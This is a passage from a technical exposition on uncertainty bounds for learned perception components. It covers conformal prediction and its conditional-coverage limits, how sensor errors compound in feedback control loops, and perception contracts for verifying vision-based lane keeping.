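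The proof compares two worlds that differ only in the errors inside a small patch of states around some x. The patch is so small that the calibration data almost certainly include no case from it. If one case in a million falls in the patch, for example, 1,000 calibration cases all miss it with probability 99.9%. In the second world, errors inside the patch can reach a kilometre. The calibration data look the same in both worlds, so the method gives the same bounds in both. The guarantee must hold in the second world too, so the bound inside the patch has to allow for a kilometre of error even in the first. The same argument works for any distance, so the bound at x must be infinite with probability at least 1 − a. In classification, the prediction set must contain, on average, at least a share 1 − a of all the labels.

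Each of these conditions matters. For example, if one exact x keeps recurring, the engineer can calibrate on those cases alone. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for the mean and median at a given input, so the same kind of limit applies to the error profile itself.

### Coverage on every subset above a minimum size

An engineer might exclude very rare situations and ask only for coverage of 1 − a on every subset of states with probability at least d. Barber, Candès and colleagues showed in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) that relaxing the requirement this way barely helps.

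A bound with marginal coverage 1 − ad achieves this trivially. Failures then make up at most ad of all cases, so even if they all fall in one subset of probability d, the failure rate there is at most ad/d = a. With a = 0.1 and d = 0.05, this method needs 99.5% marginal coverage to guarantee 90% coverage on every subset that makes up at least 5% of cases.

Barber and colleagues proved that no method does essentially better. Let L(p) be the shortest average interval with marginal coverage p that someone who knew the distribution could construct. If no single x has positive probability, any method with the guarantee has an average interval length of at least

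the smallest value, for c from 0 to 1, of (1 − a)/(1 − ca) × L(1 − cad)

Setting c = 1 gives L(1 − ad), the length of the trivial solution. A smaller c corresponds to choosing at random between an even wider interval, given most of the time, and an empty one, which is of little practical use. For normal errors with a constant spread, when a = 0.1 and d = 0.05, the minimum is at c = 1. The resulting 99.5% interval is 1.7 times as wide as the 90% interval and needs at least 199 calibration cases instead of 9.

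The result is so strict because "every subset" includes scattered collections of states that have nothing in common except large errors. Limiting the guarantee to simple shapes, such as balls of neighbouring states, can make it achievable. Whether it does depends on the *VC dimension* of the collection of shapes, which is the largest number of points from which the shapes can pick out every possible subset. For balls in a space with D variables, the VC dimension is D + 1. Barber and colleagues showed that useful bounds are possible when the VC dimension is small compared with dN. When it reaches 2N + 2, the lower limit on length applies again, at least for methods whose guarantee needs only exchangeability.

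Balls in a four-variable state space have a VC dimension of 5. For grey images of 100 by 100 pixels, the VC dimension is 10,001, so fewer than 5,000 calibration images would be too few even in principle. This is a good reason to guarantee coverage over a few physical variables instead of over images.

### Calibrating each group separately

The simplest way around the impossibility result is to guarantee coverage for each of a few groups instead of at almost every x. Vovk showed that if each case belongs to one group and the engineer fixes the groups before calibrating, running the conformal procedure separately within each group guarantees coverage in all of them. In the corridor, this gives bounds of about 0.04 m in the middle and 0.78 m beside the wall. In the spam test, it brought the error rates to 5.10% for email and 5.15% for spam. Geng and colleagues extend the idea to regions of a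 state space and to whole runs, as a later section explains.

Coverage is still only an average within each group, and every group needs its own data. Vovk suggests at least about 100 cases in each. Rare groups often have far fewer, as Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, found with photographs of 1,081 plant species. Some species had thousands of training images and others only a handful. The researchers aimed for 90% marginal coverage:

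| Method | Average number of species in a set | Species covered less than half the time |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all species | 1.57 | 421 |
| A separate threshold for each species | 780 | 0 |
| One threshold, adjusted for rarity | 2.57 | 180 |

Separate thresholds give very large sets because a 90% threshold requires at least nine calibration images, and a species with fewer gets an infinite threshold, so it appears in every set. The rarity adjustment divides the network's probability for each species by that species' share of the training data, which makes rare species more likely to enter a set. This improves their coverage, but the method guarantees coverage only on average. The counts in the last column are rough because 69% of the species had fewer than ten test images.

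Ding and colleagues also tried averaging the two kinds of threshold. With 99% of the weight on a species' own threshold and 1% on the common one, the average set shrank from 780 species to 7.6. The theoretical guarantee is weaker, at 80% marginal coverage, although measured coverage stayed close to 90%.

A newer method guarantees average coverage across species. Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026), in *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees*, weight each calibration image so that rare species count as much as common ones. They tested the method on 330 of the plant species, chosen because they had enough images for a reliable test. For a target of 95%, the sets contained 4.4 species on average, against 263 with separate thresholds. The weights can also favour rare species. When the 33 rarest counted ten times as much as the others, ordinary conformal prediction with a 90% target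 covered 65.6% by this measure, and the weighted version covered 90.1%. This is probably the best compromise when most groups are too small to calibrate separately, but an individual species can still have poor coverage.

### Bounds that follow the estimated error

Groups are unnecessary if the bound can vary smoothly with the estimated error. For this, the network outputs a spread s along with its estimate. The engineer calibrates the ratio |v|/s instead of the error size |v|, finds the ratio's 95% limit q, and uses q × s as the bound. Marginal coverage holds however bad s is. Pointwise coverage also requires the ratio to have the same distribution in every state, which calibration does not ensure.

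If s is right everywhere in the corridor, q is about 1.96, and the bounds are again 0.04 m and 0.78 m. If s is right in mid-corridor but half what it should be beside the wall, q rises only to about 2.23. Coverage is then 97% in mid-corridor and 73% beside the wall, but still 95% on average.

*Conformalized quantile regression*, which Romano and colleagues proposed in 2019, also handles lopsided errors. A model learns a lower and an upper limit for the answer at each input, and a conformal step then moves both limits outward or inward by the same amount. To learn a limit that 95% of values stay below, training uses the *pinball loss*, which adds 0.95 for each unit by which a value exceeds the limit and 0.05 for each unit by which it falls below it. The method again guarantees marginal coverage, but pointwise coverage depends on how well the model has learned the limits.

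It is difficult to check how close a method comes to pointwise coverage. According to *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026), many papers only check coverage within a few coarse bins of test cases. In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) instead train a classifier to predict from x whether the bound will hold. If coverage is 90% everywhere, no classifier can do better than always predicting a 90% chance. If a classifier does better, the size of its improvement gives an estimate of the average deviation from 90%. This estimate tends to be too low, so a small value does not prove that coverage is even.

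In a test with eight input variables, only one of which affected the spread, a bound of constant width had a true average deviation of 9.8 percentage points. The classifier method estimated this deviation at 9.1 points from 1,500 test cases. The usual check, which groups similar inputs and averages their coverage gaps, gave 1.6 points, hardly more than the 1.4 it gave for perfect bounds. In a simpler example with one variable, conformalized quantile regression reduced the estimated deviation from 7.6 points to 1.5. Braun and colleagues also compared methods on 12 real datasets. The methods designed for conditional coverage came closest to achieving it, but often produced larger prediction sets.

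### Guarantees over a chosen class of shifts

Real groups overlap, since a state can be foggy, dark and close to a wall at once. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, handle overlapping groups by rewriting the goal. Let C be 1 if the bound holds and 0 if it fails. Coverage of exactly 1 − a at every point is equivalent to

E[w(x) (C − (1 − a))] = 0 for every function w

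where E is the average over all cases. A non-negative w describes a *covariate shift*, a change in how often each x occurs. If w is 1 everywhere, the equation is marginal coverage. If w is 1 in fog and 0 elsewhere, it is coverage in fog. A smooth bump centred one metre from the wall describes a deployment that spends most of its time there. The equation cannot hold for every w, so the engineer chooses m functions and asks for it to hold for all their weighted sums.

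To achieve this, the method fits a threshold g(x), itself a weighted sum of those m functions, by minimizing the pinball loss over the calibration errors and the new error together. The new error is unknown, so the method in effect tries every possible value and keeps those that do not exceed the threshold fitted with them. At the minimum, a small change to g in the direction of any w in the class leaves the loss unchanged. Apart from cases exactly on the threshold, this means that

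Σ w(xᵢ) (Cᵢ − (1 − a)) = 0

over all N + 1 cases. The fit treats the new case exactly like the others, so the equation also holds for the new case on average.

Gibbs and colleagues prove coverage of at least 1 − a under every non-negative shift in the class. With m groups and continuous errors, coverage in a group G exceeds the target by at most m/((N + 1)P(G)). For ten groups and 10,000 calibration cases, that is 2 percentage points in a group with 5% of the cases. With 1,000 calibration cases it is 20 points, which places no limit on a 90% target because coverage can't exceed 100%, so the error bounds might be far too wide. The guarantee depends on whether the engineer included the right functions and whether the errors at each x stay the same after the shift.

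### Multicalibration

A bound with the right coverage in fog can still be too small for some foggy cases and too large for others. *Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018 for predicted probabilities, checks for this. Within each group on a list, the cases given the same predicted probability must have an average outcome close to that probability. The model in the previous section that was underconfident on one kind of question and overconfident on another is calibrated overall, but it is not multicalibrated if the list includes both kinds. For error bounds, the equivalent requirement is coverage of about 1 − a for each combination of group and bound size.

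The algorithm looks for a combination of group and predicted value where the average outcome differs from the prediction by more than a tolerance t. It shifts those predictions by the difference and repeats the search. If each combination contains at least a share r of the cases, each shift lowers the mean squared error by at least rt². That error starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below 0, so the algorithm stops after at most 1/(rt²) shifts. For t = 0.05 and combinations with at least 1% of the cases, the limit is 40,000 shifts.

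Multicalibration needs enough data in every combination, and it gives no guarantee for a group that nobody listed. A search for hidden regions, such as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's, can find candidate groups to add, as long as calibration uses data that the search did not.

### Assuming that the error changes smoothly

The impossibility proof relies on errors that change abruptly within a very small region. If the distribution of the error changes only gradually with x, nearby calibration cases give some information about the error at a state that never occurred in the data. Lei and Wasserman divide the inputs into small cells and calibrate each cell separately, which guarantees coverage within each cell. Under their smoothness conditions, coverage at each point approaches the target as the amount of data grows and the cells shrink.

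This result holds in the limit as the amount of data grows. With a fixed amount of data, the engineer also needs to know how fast the error can change, as the deterministic bounds of Dean and colleagues require. Calibration data alone cannot confirm this maximum rate, because they can miss a small patch where the error changes faster, such as a single pane of glass in the corridor wall. The engineer has to justify the rate from the physics of the sensor or from tests aimed at likely exceptions.

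### When deployment differs from calibration

Even marginal coverage depends on exchangeability, which deployment can break in two ways. The first is a change in how often each state occurs. The pooled bound of 0.27 m holds in all mid-corridor cases but only half of those beside the wall. If a vehicle starts spending half its time beside the wall, coverage falls from 95% to 75%. The separate bounds of 0.04 m for mid-corridor and 0.78 m for beside the wall still cover 95% of cases, because the errors within each group haven't changed. If the engineer knows the new frequencies, weighting each calibration case by the ratio of new to old frequency restores coverage, unless the vehicle enters states that the calibration data lack.

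The errors at a given state can also change. If a scratched lens doubles every error, the separate bounds reach only about one standard deviation of the new errors, and their coverage falls from 95% to 67%. Reweighting the states does not fix this, so the engineer needs new calibration data.

A general formula limits the loss. Harris and Liu (2025), in *Locally Adaptive Conformal Inference for Operator Models*, use a result from 2023 by Barber and others:

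coverage ≥ 1 − a − Σ wᵢ Dᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of calibration case i. Dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the errors changes if case i and the new case are swapped, from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change). Suppose cases from an old camera carry 10% of the weight and have D = 1, while the rest have D = 0. A 95% bound then has at least 85% coverage. If D is 1 for every case, the formula gives no guarantee. In practice D is unknown, so Harris and Liu assume that similar inputs have similar error distributions. They can then limit the loss of coverage by a weighted average of the distances between the new input and the calibration inputs.

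Such losses seldom show up in benchmarks. Vovk splits the data at random, as do Bhattacharyya and colleagues, so the calibration and test cases are exchangeable. Their coverage figures show that the methods work as the theorems predict, but not how well they would work with a new camera or in a new building. In a closed loop, the component's own errors can cause the data to shift.

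## Errors that push the system into worse states

In a closed loop, an error can move the vehicle into a state where the component is less accurate, and the next error may then move the vehicle further. Whether the errors keep compounding depends on how fast the component's error grows with distance from the intended path and how strongly the controller reacts to it.

### A loop with one variable

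Let x be a vehicle's distance from the centre line of the corridor, in metres, with positive values to the left. At each step the controller reads an estimate y and steers halfway back to the line:

x′ = x + u,  u = −0.5y,  y = x + e(x)

Here x′ is the distance at the next step and e(x) is the error. Suppose |e(x)| is at most R + S|x|. R is the error bound on the centre line, and the *slope* S is the amount by which the bound grows per metre. Substituting gives

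x′ = 0.5x − 0.5e(x), so |x′| ≤ 0.5(1 + S)|x| + 0.5R

If S is less than 1, the factor in front of |x| is also less than 1, and the vehicle settles within R/(1 − S) of the line. For R = 0.1 m:

| Slope S | Largest growth factor per step | Distance within which the vehicle settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 m |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.125 m |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.0 m |
| 1.1 | 1.05 | no limit |

All four estimators have the same error bound on the centre line, where careful test drives collect most of their data. But with S = 1.1 and the worst possible errors, a vehicle that starts exactly on the line is 1.05ⁿ − 1 metres from it after n steps, assuming it doesn't hit a wall. That is 0.05 m after one step, 0.63 m after ten and 10.5 m after fifty.

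The threshold is at S = 1 because a reading helps only if it puts the vehicle on the correct side of the line. With S = 0.9, a vehicle 1 m to the left can have an error of −1 m, which makes the reading zero, so the controller does nothing. Beyond 1 m, the reading has the right sign and the vehicle moves back toward the line. With S = 1.1, the error can exceed the vehicle's distance from the line at any position, so the controller may steer away from the line.

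If the controller steers more gently, correcting 10% of the reading instead of 50%, the vehicle takes longer to settle, but the limit is still R/(1 − S). Overcorrecting raises the limit. With S = 0.2, correcting 150% of the reading raises it from 0.125 m to 0.75 m.

An estimator with a small slope can keep the vehicle closer to the line than one that is more accurate on the line. With R = 0.05 m and S = 0.9, the vehicle stays within 0.5 m, while with R = 0.20 m and S = 0.2, it stays within 0.25 m. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) prove a related trade-off in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*. Estimators with the lowest mean squared error under the noise statistics learned in training tend to do badly when the real sensor behaves differently. More varied training data make the system robust but limit its accuracy in normal conditions.

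### Why test error predicts driving poorly

Driving experiments show the same gap between a network's errors on recorded data and its behaviour when it controls the car. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) compares the prediction errors of a diverse set of driving networks with how well they drove in a simulator. The correlation was surprisingly weak, and a network with very low prediction error could drive catastrophically. Errors on images from side-mounted cameras predicted driving quality better than errors on front-camera images alone. This is probably because a side camera sees roughly what the front camera would see after the car had drifted, so its images test how the network errs away from the intended path.

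The way errors add up over time also matters. Ten small steering errors to the left take a car off the road, while ten that alternate between left and right mostly cancel. *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) converts predicted steering, throttle and brake commands into the path the car would follow. Errors in this path correlated better with closed-loop driving success than errors in the separate commands did.

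The problem is severe in *imitation learning*, where a network learns to copy an expert's actions from recorded runs. The recordings contain only states the expert visited, so a small mistake can take the system to a state the data doesn't cover. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that such mistakes can compound even if the physics and the expert are both smooth and stable. For some such tasks, the error of any method that produces simple, smooth controllers grows exponentially with the length of the run, relative to the best achievable error on the expert's own states. When the actions are discrete tokens, the error grows at most polynomially, which is relevant to language-model agents whose mistakes lead to more mistakes.

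### A guarantee near the training data

Dean and colleagues extend the one-variable argument to camera images and states with several variables. They assume a linear controller and known linear physics, x′ = Ax + Bu + Hw, where w is an outside disturbance, such as a change of target. The network has learned from images taken at known states, the *training points*. The theorem uses five numbers, each a worst case over the whole run:

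- R₀ is the largest error at any training point.
- S is the slope, now measured from the training points. If a state is a distance d from a training point, its error differs from the error at that point by at most Sd.
- r is the distance from the training points up to which the slope bound holds.
- D is the *nominal deviation*, the furthest the system would get from the training points if the sensor were perfect.
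- G is the *closed-loop gain*, the largest factor by which the loop turns measurement error into deviation of the state.

In the corridor loop, G is 1. A constant error of 0.1 m eventually puts the vehicle 0.1 m off the line, and no other sequence of errors of that size takes it further.

The proof joins two lemmas. One is that "closeness implies generalization". If the system stays within a distance d of the training points, and d is at most r, its largest error E satisfies

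E ≤ R₀ + Sd

Dean and colleagues use the same inequality to define what they call a safe set. Around each training point they draw a ball containing the states where the point's own error plus S times the distance from that point is at most a chosen value γ. Points with smaller errors get larger balls, and the safe set is the union of all the balls. The sensor is reliable at the states in this set, but the definition doesn't ensure that they are clear of the walls.

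The other lemma is that "generalization implies closeness". Because the loop is linear, its deviation is the sum of what the disturbances cause and what the measurement errors cause, so

d ≤ D + GE

Each lemma needs the conclusion of the other. Substituting the error bound into the deviation bound gives

d ≤ D + G(R₀ + Sd), so d ≤ (D + GR₀)/(1 − SG)

and substituting the other way round gives

E ≤ R₀ + S(D + GE), so E ≤ (SD + R₀)/(1 − SG)

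Both results require SG < 1, which control engineers call a *small-gain condition*. An error of one unit causes a deviation of up to G, which causes a further error of up to SG, then another of up to (SG)², and so on. If SG is below 1, these errors add up to at most 1/(1 − SG). Otherwise the sum has no limit.

The error bound in the preprint has D where the substitution gives SD. When D is not zero, the printed bound is valid but larger than necessary if S is below 1, and too small if S is above 1. For example, with R₀ = 0.1, S = 2, G = 0.25 and D = 0.4, the two lemmas allow an error of 1.8, but the printed formula gives 1.0. The mistake does not affect the condition under which the theorem holds.

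That condition comes from the limited reach of the slope bound. The deviation must not exceed r, and rearranging this requirement gives

G ≤ (1 − D/r)/(S + R₀/r)

Small errors keep the system near the data, and being near the data keeps the errors small. This reasoning is not circular, because each state depends only on earlier errors. If every error so far has satisfied the bound, the next state is within r of a training point, so the next error satisfies the bound too.

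In the corridor loop with R₀ = 0.1 m, D = 0.05 m, r = 0.5 m and G = 1, the right-hand side is 2.25 when S = 0.2. This is greater than G, so the theorem applies, and the vehicle stays within 0.19 m of the training points with errors below 0.14 m. When S = 0.9, the right-hand side falls to 0.82. The theorem then does not apply, even though SG is less than 1, because the deviation could reach 1.5 m and the slope bound holds only up to 0.5 m.

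Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022), in *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules*, extend the idea to a class of nonlinear systems. Their error bound holds with high probability in a trusted region near the data. A planner searches for paths that the controller can follow safely despite its errors.

### How pessimistic the condition is

Dean and colleagues show that the small-gain condition cannot be relaxed for some systems, even though small-gain arguments are often considered pessimistic because they are based on the worst error at every step. In these systems, a constant error does as much harm as any other error of the same size. If G is 1/S or more, there is a smooth error function with slope S for which the target state is no longer stable.

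The corridor loop is one of these systems. If e(x) = −x, the slope has size 1 and every reading is zero, so the vehicle never returns to the line. Dean and colleagues give an example with two variables, the position and speed of an object that a controller pushes.

The result proves that some error function with this slope makes the controller fail, but others may be harmless. For example, e(x) = 2x has slope 2, well above the threshold. The reading is then 3x, so x′ = x − 1.5x = −0.5x, and the vehicle's distance from the line halves at every step. The theorem uses only the size of the error, so an engineer who also knows its direction can sometimes guarantee more.

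### Tests against controllers that ignore the profile

Dean and colleagues tested the theorem in two simulated settings. One used 64-by-64-pixel images of a blurry white circle on a black background. The other used 800-by-600-pixel dashboard images from the driving simulator CARLA. In both, the steered object had to follow a repeating path under simplified physics, with its position along each axis controlled separately.

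A linear model estimated positions for the circle, and two methods estimated them for the car. One was a network with a single convolutional layer, trained on about 30,000 images. The other was *visual odometry*, which used about 200 images. It matches features in a new image with those in stored images from known positions, then calculates the camera's position geometrically.

The experiments compared two standard controllers with versions designed to satisfy the theorem's condition. The *LQG* controller minimizes the average squared deviation and control effort, assuming normally distributed noise of fixed spread. The *L₁* controller minimizes the worst deviation for errors up to a fixed size. Neither accounts for errors that grow as the system moves away from the training data. Over 200 runs per setting, the standard controllers drove the system away from that data until the position estimates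 failed. The constrained versions kept it near the data.

The results support the mechanism more than the worst-case guarantee. Dean and colleagues report medians and quartiles, which do not show how the worst few runs went, and a real car has more complicated physics. Visual odometry also breaks the smoothness assumption when it matches the wrong features, although the constrained controllers still behaved safely with it. In a poster on the same work, Dean and colleagues report that visual odometry failed less often than the network and link this to the different slopes of the two error profiles.

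### The cost of dense coverage

The theorem requires a value for S. To estimate it, Dean and colleagues sample a grid of states around each training point, take the steepest slope they find, and add a margin for steeper slopes that may lie between the grid points. The margin shrinks as the grid gets finer, but it again depends on an assumed limit on how fast the error can change.

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables, which is a serious objection to the whole approach. If the grid's spacing is one twentieth of r, it needs about 20 points per variable, which makes 400 points around each training point for two variables, 160,000 for four and 64 million for six.

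A low average error does not guarantee safety. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) gives an example of an unstable system whose sensor is perfect throughout an interval except at one point. At that point, and everywhere outside the interval, the sensor reads zero. The average error inside the interval is zero, because a single point has no weight in the average. But a target path can lead the system to exactly that point. The controller then fails to correct the system, which leaves the interval, and the deviation grows without limit. A system is unlikely to hit one exact point in practice, but a small region where the sensor fails would have the same effect.

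Dean and Recht therefore look for an error bound that holds everywhere in a region. During training, a second, noisier sensor measures the position while the vehicle drives to evenly spread points. The method estimates the position for a new image by taking a weighted average of the measured positions for similar training images. The controller is *certainty equivalent*, meaning it treats this estimate as the true position. The control loop is still safe if the error is small enough throughout the region and the region is large enough to contain the deviations that the error causes.

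They compare this controller with the same controller given perfect estimates. The extra cost, which reflects the worst deviation and control effort, shrinks with the number of training samples T roughly as

(1/T)^(1/(p + 4))

where p is the number of variables that affect the image. Halving the limit on the extra cost takes about 2^(p + 4) times as many samples, or 64 times as many when p = 2. So the growth is still exponential, but only in the variables that the camera can see. If a drone has twelve state variables and its images depend only on its position and orientation, then p is 6. Halving the limit then takes 1,024 times as many samples, against 65,536 if all twelve counted.

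In simulations, a drone with a downward-facing camera learned from about 2,000 images taken along circles with radii of 35 to 45 m. It could then follow an ellipse measuring 38 m by 40 m from centre to edge, which lay inside the sampled ring. On a 32 m by 40 m ellipse, it entered a sparsely sampled area, where its errors grew until it left the training region. It briefly regained a good position estimate but did not recover.

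A simulated car failed on a path that lay entirely inside the sampled ring. Its images depended on its heading as well as its position, and the training drives had sampled positions densely but covered too few headings at each one.

The car stayed on the path when it used *SLAM* (simultaneous localization and mapping), which adds new images to its map as the car drives and starts each estimate from the previous frame. In tests of the position estimates alone, SLAM had large errors only where a building, a wall or a statue blocked the view. Methods that use the geometry of a scene can evidently work with far fewer samples than the theory requires. But the guarantee covers the weighted-average method and not SLAM, so the objection about sample size still applies to the proven results. The objection is weaker for a vehicle on a known route with two or three relevant variables, where dense coverage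 is realistic, than for open roads with changing weather and traffic, where it is infeasible.

### Random errors in proportion to the state

The small-gain condition assumes that every error is as harmful as possible. If the errors are random and independent from step to step, the loop can tolerate larger ones. Ding, Peres and colleagues (2016), in *When Multiplicative Noise Stymies Control*, study the system

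x′ = ax − u,  y = Zx

where a is the factor by which the deviation grows without control, as for a pendulum that is starting to fall. Z is a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, drawn afresh at each step. The error is (Z − 1)x, so its typical size is σ|x|, and σ plays a role similar to that of the slope S.

If the controller applies u = dy for some constant d, each step multiplies the mean squared deviation by

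a² − 2ad + d²(1 + σ²)

This is smallest at d = a/(1 + σ²), where it equals a²σ²/(1 + σ²). The mean squared deviation therefore stays bounded only if

a² ≤ 1 + 1/σ²

With a = 1.2, σ can be as large as 1.5. In the worst-case analysis, no linear controller for this system can have a gain below a, so the small-gain condition requires a slope below 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

The same limit appeared in the 1970s in work on uncertain physics. Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1977), in *The uncertainty threshold principle*, showed that optimal control over an unlimited time has no solution once the uncertainty in a system's parameters passes a threshold. For x′ = ax + bu with a and b random at each step and x measured exactly, Ku, Athans and Varaiya (1977), in *The Effects of Discounted Cost on the Uncertainty Threshold Principle*, prove that a linear controller can stabilize the mean squared deviation only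 if

m = E[a²] − (E[ab])²/E[b²] < 1

If a is fixed and b has mean 1 and standard deviation σ, then m is a²σ²/(1 + σ²). This is the same expression as for the noisy sensor, because in both cases the correction that reaches the system is a random multiple of x.

They also found that a controller can be optimal and still unstable. Many design methods discount the future, which means multiplying the cost of each later step by a further factor such as 0.95. An optimal controller then exists for any m below 1/0.95, or about 1.05. But if m is 1.03, the mean squared deviation grows without limit under that controller, because the discount shrinks the cost faster than the deviation grows. Ignoring the noise can also cause instability. According to *Anomaly Detection Under Multiplicative Noise Model Uncertainty* (2021), it is easy to find systems that an LQG controller destabilizes because its design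 leaves out this kind of noise.

A more complex controller helps little. Ding, Peres and colleagues prove that a linear controller cannot do better by using past readings. A nonlinear one that uses the previous reading can, but for σ = 1 their example raises the largest tolerable a from 1.4142 to only 1.4158. If a is large enough, no controller works, and the probability that the deviation stays below any fixed limit falls to zero over time. Roughly, a reading with proportional noise gives only the order of magnitude of x, which is too little information to cancel fast growth.

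Between these limits, the mean squared deviation can grow without bound even though the deviation shrinks in most runs. Suppose a = 1.8, σ = 1, the noise is normal, and the controller corrects for the full measured deviation (d = a). Each step then multiplies the deviation by 1.8 times a standard normal number. The mean squared deviation more than triples at every step, but a typical run shrinks by about 5% per step. The growth in the average comes from rare runs with enormous deviations, which could easily be absent from a few hundred simulations.

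Recent work extends the mean-square approach to more realistic loops. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) treats perception as switching at random between modes with different errors and gives a sufficient condition for the mean squared state to stay bounded. *Feedback Stabilization for Sampled Linear Systems with Control-linear Noise* (2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition when noise grows with the control input and measurements arrive at fixed intervals, as in spacecraft guidance.

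The assumption that errors are independent from step to step is doubtful for cameras. In the corridor loop with a slope of 1.1, ignoring the small constant R, the error is 1.1|x|. If its sign is random at each step, the distance is multiplied by 1.05 or −0.05 with equal probability, and the vehicle soon returns to the line. If low sun gives the error the same harmful sign in every frame, the factor is always 1.05 and the vehicle drifts into the wall.

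## Using an error bound when the true state is unknown

The error bound in the corridor loop depends on x, the vehicle's true distance from the centre line. In operation the vehicle has only the estimate y, so it can't look up the bound.

### A car in fog

Suppose a car's detector reports the distance to the nearest vehicle ahead, up to 100 m, and reports 100 m if it finds nothing. Careful tests have produced these bounds:

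| True state | Error bound |
|---|---|
| Empty road, any weather | 1 m |
| Vehicle 40 m ahead, clear air | 2 m |
| Vehicle 40 m ahead, thick fog | 60 m |

The car is now in thick fog, 40 m behind a stopped lorry, and the detector reports 100 m. If the software looks up the error bound for the reported state, an empty road, it finds 1 m and concludes that the road is clear for at least 99 m. Every row of the table is correct, but the software has used the wrong row because it chose the row based on the detector's incorrect report.

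Looking up the error bound at states near the estimated state would help only if the software had a limit on how far away the true state could be. That limit is the error bound at the true state, which is the unknown value. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) describes the same circularity for control barrier functions, which restrict a controller to commands that keep the system in a safe set. The restriction depends on the true state, but the controller has only an estimate of it.

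One approach is to use the bound before the system moves. In *VISION-SLS*, Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026) plan a robot's path together with a tube of states that it could occupy along the way, and allow for the errors possible inside the tube. The robot then doesn't need to look up a bound as it drives. Another approach is to work backwards from the component's report to the true states that could have led to it. This requires a more exact description of what the component may output in each state.

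### Perception contracts

A *perception contract* is a map M from each true state x to a set M(x) of outputs that the component may give there. Write o(x, e) for the component's actual output, where e is the environment, such as the weather and lighting. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two conditions:

- *Conformance*: o(x, e) is in M(x) for every state x in a region X and every environment e in a set E.
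- *Correctness*: the closed loop meets its safety requirement even if the component returns an arbitrary output from M(x) at each step.

If X contains every state the system can reach, the two conditions together imply safety, because correctness covers every run the real component could produce. The split is useful because correctness involves only the controller, the physics and M, so verification tools can check it without any images. Conformance involves only the component, so engineers can test it one image at a time.

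The requirement on X also looks circular, since the reachable states depend on the errors. Li, Yang and colleagues point out that a much stronger result can still be proved when X is a very crude overestimate of the reachable states. Miao and colleagues use an *invariant set* R, a set of safe states that the loop should never leave. They require conformance throughout R and require every output in M(x) to lead to a next state in R. A system that starts in R therefore stays there, by the same step-by-step reasoning that Dean and colleagues use.

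In the corridor loop, x′ = x − 0.5y. Let R be the states within 1 m of the centre line. An output y is acceptable at x if |x − 0.5y| ≤ 1, so y must lie between 2x − 2 and 2x + 2. On the centre line, the reading can safely be wrong by up to 2 m in either direction. At 1 m to the left, it can be up to 3 m too far left but only 1 m too far right, because a larger error to the right would make the vehicle steer out of R. The acceptable outputs at each state in R form the largest correct contract for this controller. An estimator is safe to use if its outputs always satisfy this contract.

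### Contracts for lane keeping

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, built contracts for a simulated electric vehicle. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in each image, and the software uses them to calculate the vehicle's offset from the lane centre and its angle to the lane. They considered offsets up to 1.2 m and angles up to 15 degrees, divided these states into as many as 160 cells, and constructed M in each cell as follows:

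1. Run the network on images with known true values, and fit a linear regression from the true values to the outputs. This gives the centre of M(x), including the network's typical bias in that cell.
2. Search all states in the cell for the output closest to the centre that would make the controller break the invariant.
3. Make M(x) a ball around the centre, with a radius just below that distance.

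The contract is called *piecewise affine* because the centre is a scaled and shifted version of the true values, with a different scale and shift in each cell. The radius comes from the safety requirement instead of the data, so the contract is correct by construction. As a further check, Hsieh and colleagues replaced the network with M and verified the controller's code with CBMC, a tool that proves properties of C programs.

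Conformance could only be tested by sampling. With 300 images in a cell, a standard inequality gives 90% confidence that the true share of outputs inside M is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured share. The margin grows to about 11 points if the same confidence must cover all 160 cells at once.

In several of the smallest cells, more than 90% of the outputs fitted the contract. Almost none did in the cells near the lane centre, although those are the safest states. This was because the invariant required the combined offset and angle never to grow, which a nearly centred car cannot satisfy if it misreads its position at all. Requiring only that the combined error stay below a fixed limit removed the failures in the centre. Failures remained in the cells where the car is near the edge and pointing outward, which is a real danger.

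*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) replaced the balls with logical formulas that relate the true values to the estimates. A learning algorithm proposes a formula, written as a decision tree, that includes all the acceptable training examples in a region. An optimizer then searches for a pair of true and estimated values that satisfies the formula but breaks the invariant. If it finds one, the learning algorithm adds the pair as a counterexample and proposes another formula.

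These formulas took about 94 seconds per region, compared with 5 seconds for the balls, but they fitted better. In regions where all the training outputs were acceptable, the formulas correctly sorted 99.9% of test outputs into acceptable and unacceptable, compared with 96.4% for the balls. In the other regions, the formulas sorted 96.4% correctly and the balls 56.8%. A better formula does not make those other regions safe, because the network sometimes gives outputs there that break the invariant. No contract can satisfy both conditions there until someone improves the network or the controller. The correctness proofs also have a gap, because Astorga and colleagues accepted some contracts when the optimizer returned only false counterexamples.

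A contract can reveal an error before it causes harm. In one example, a car in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road is pointing towards the middle lane. LaneNet detects only two lanes, so the controller treats the car as being in the left one of the two and doesn't steer back. This breaks the invariant at higher speed but not at low speed. A contract that covers both speeds rejects LaneNet's output at either speed. The check needs the car's true position, so it works only where other sensors measure that position.

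### The preimage of an output

To use a contract in operation, Miao and colleagues reverse it. The *preimage* of an output y is the set of true states in which the contract allows y:

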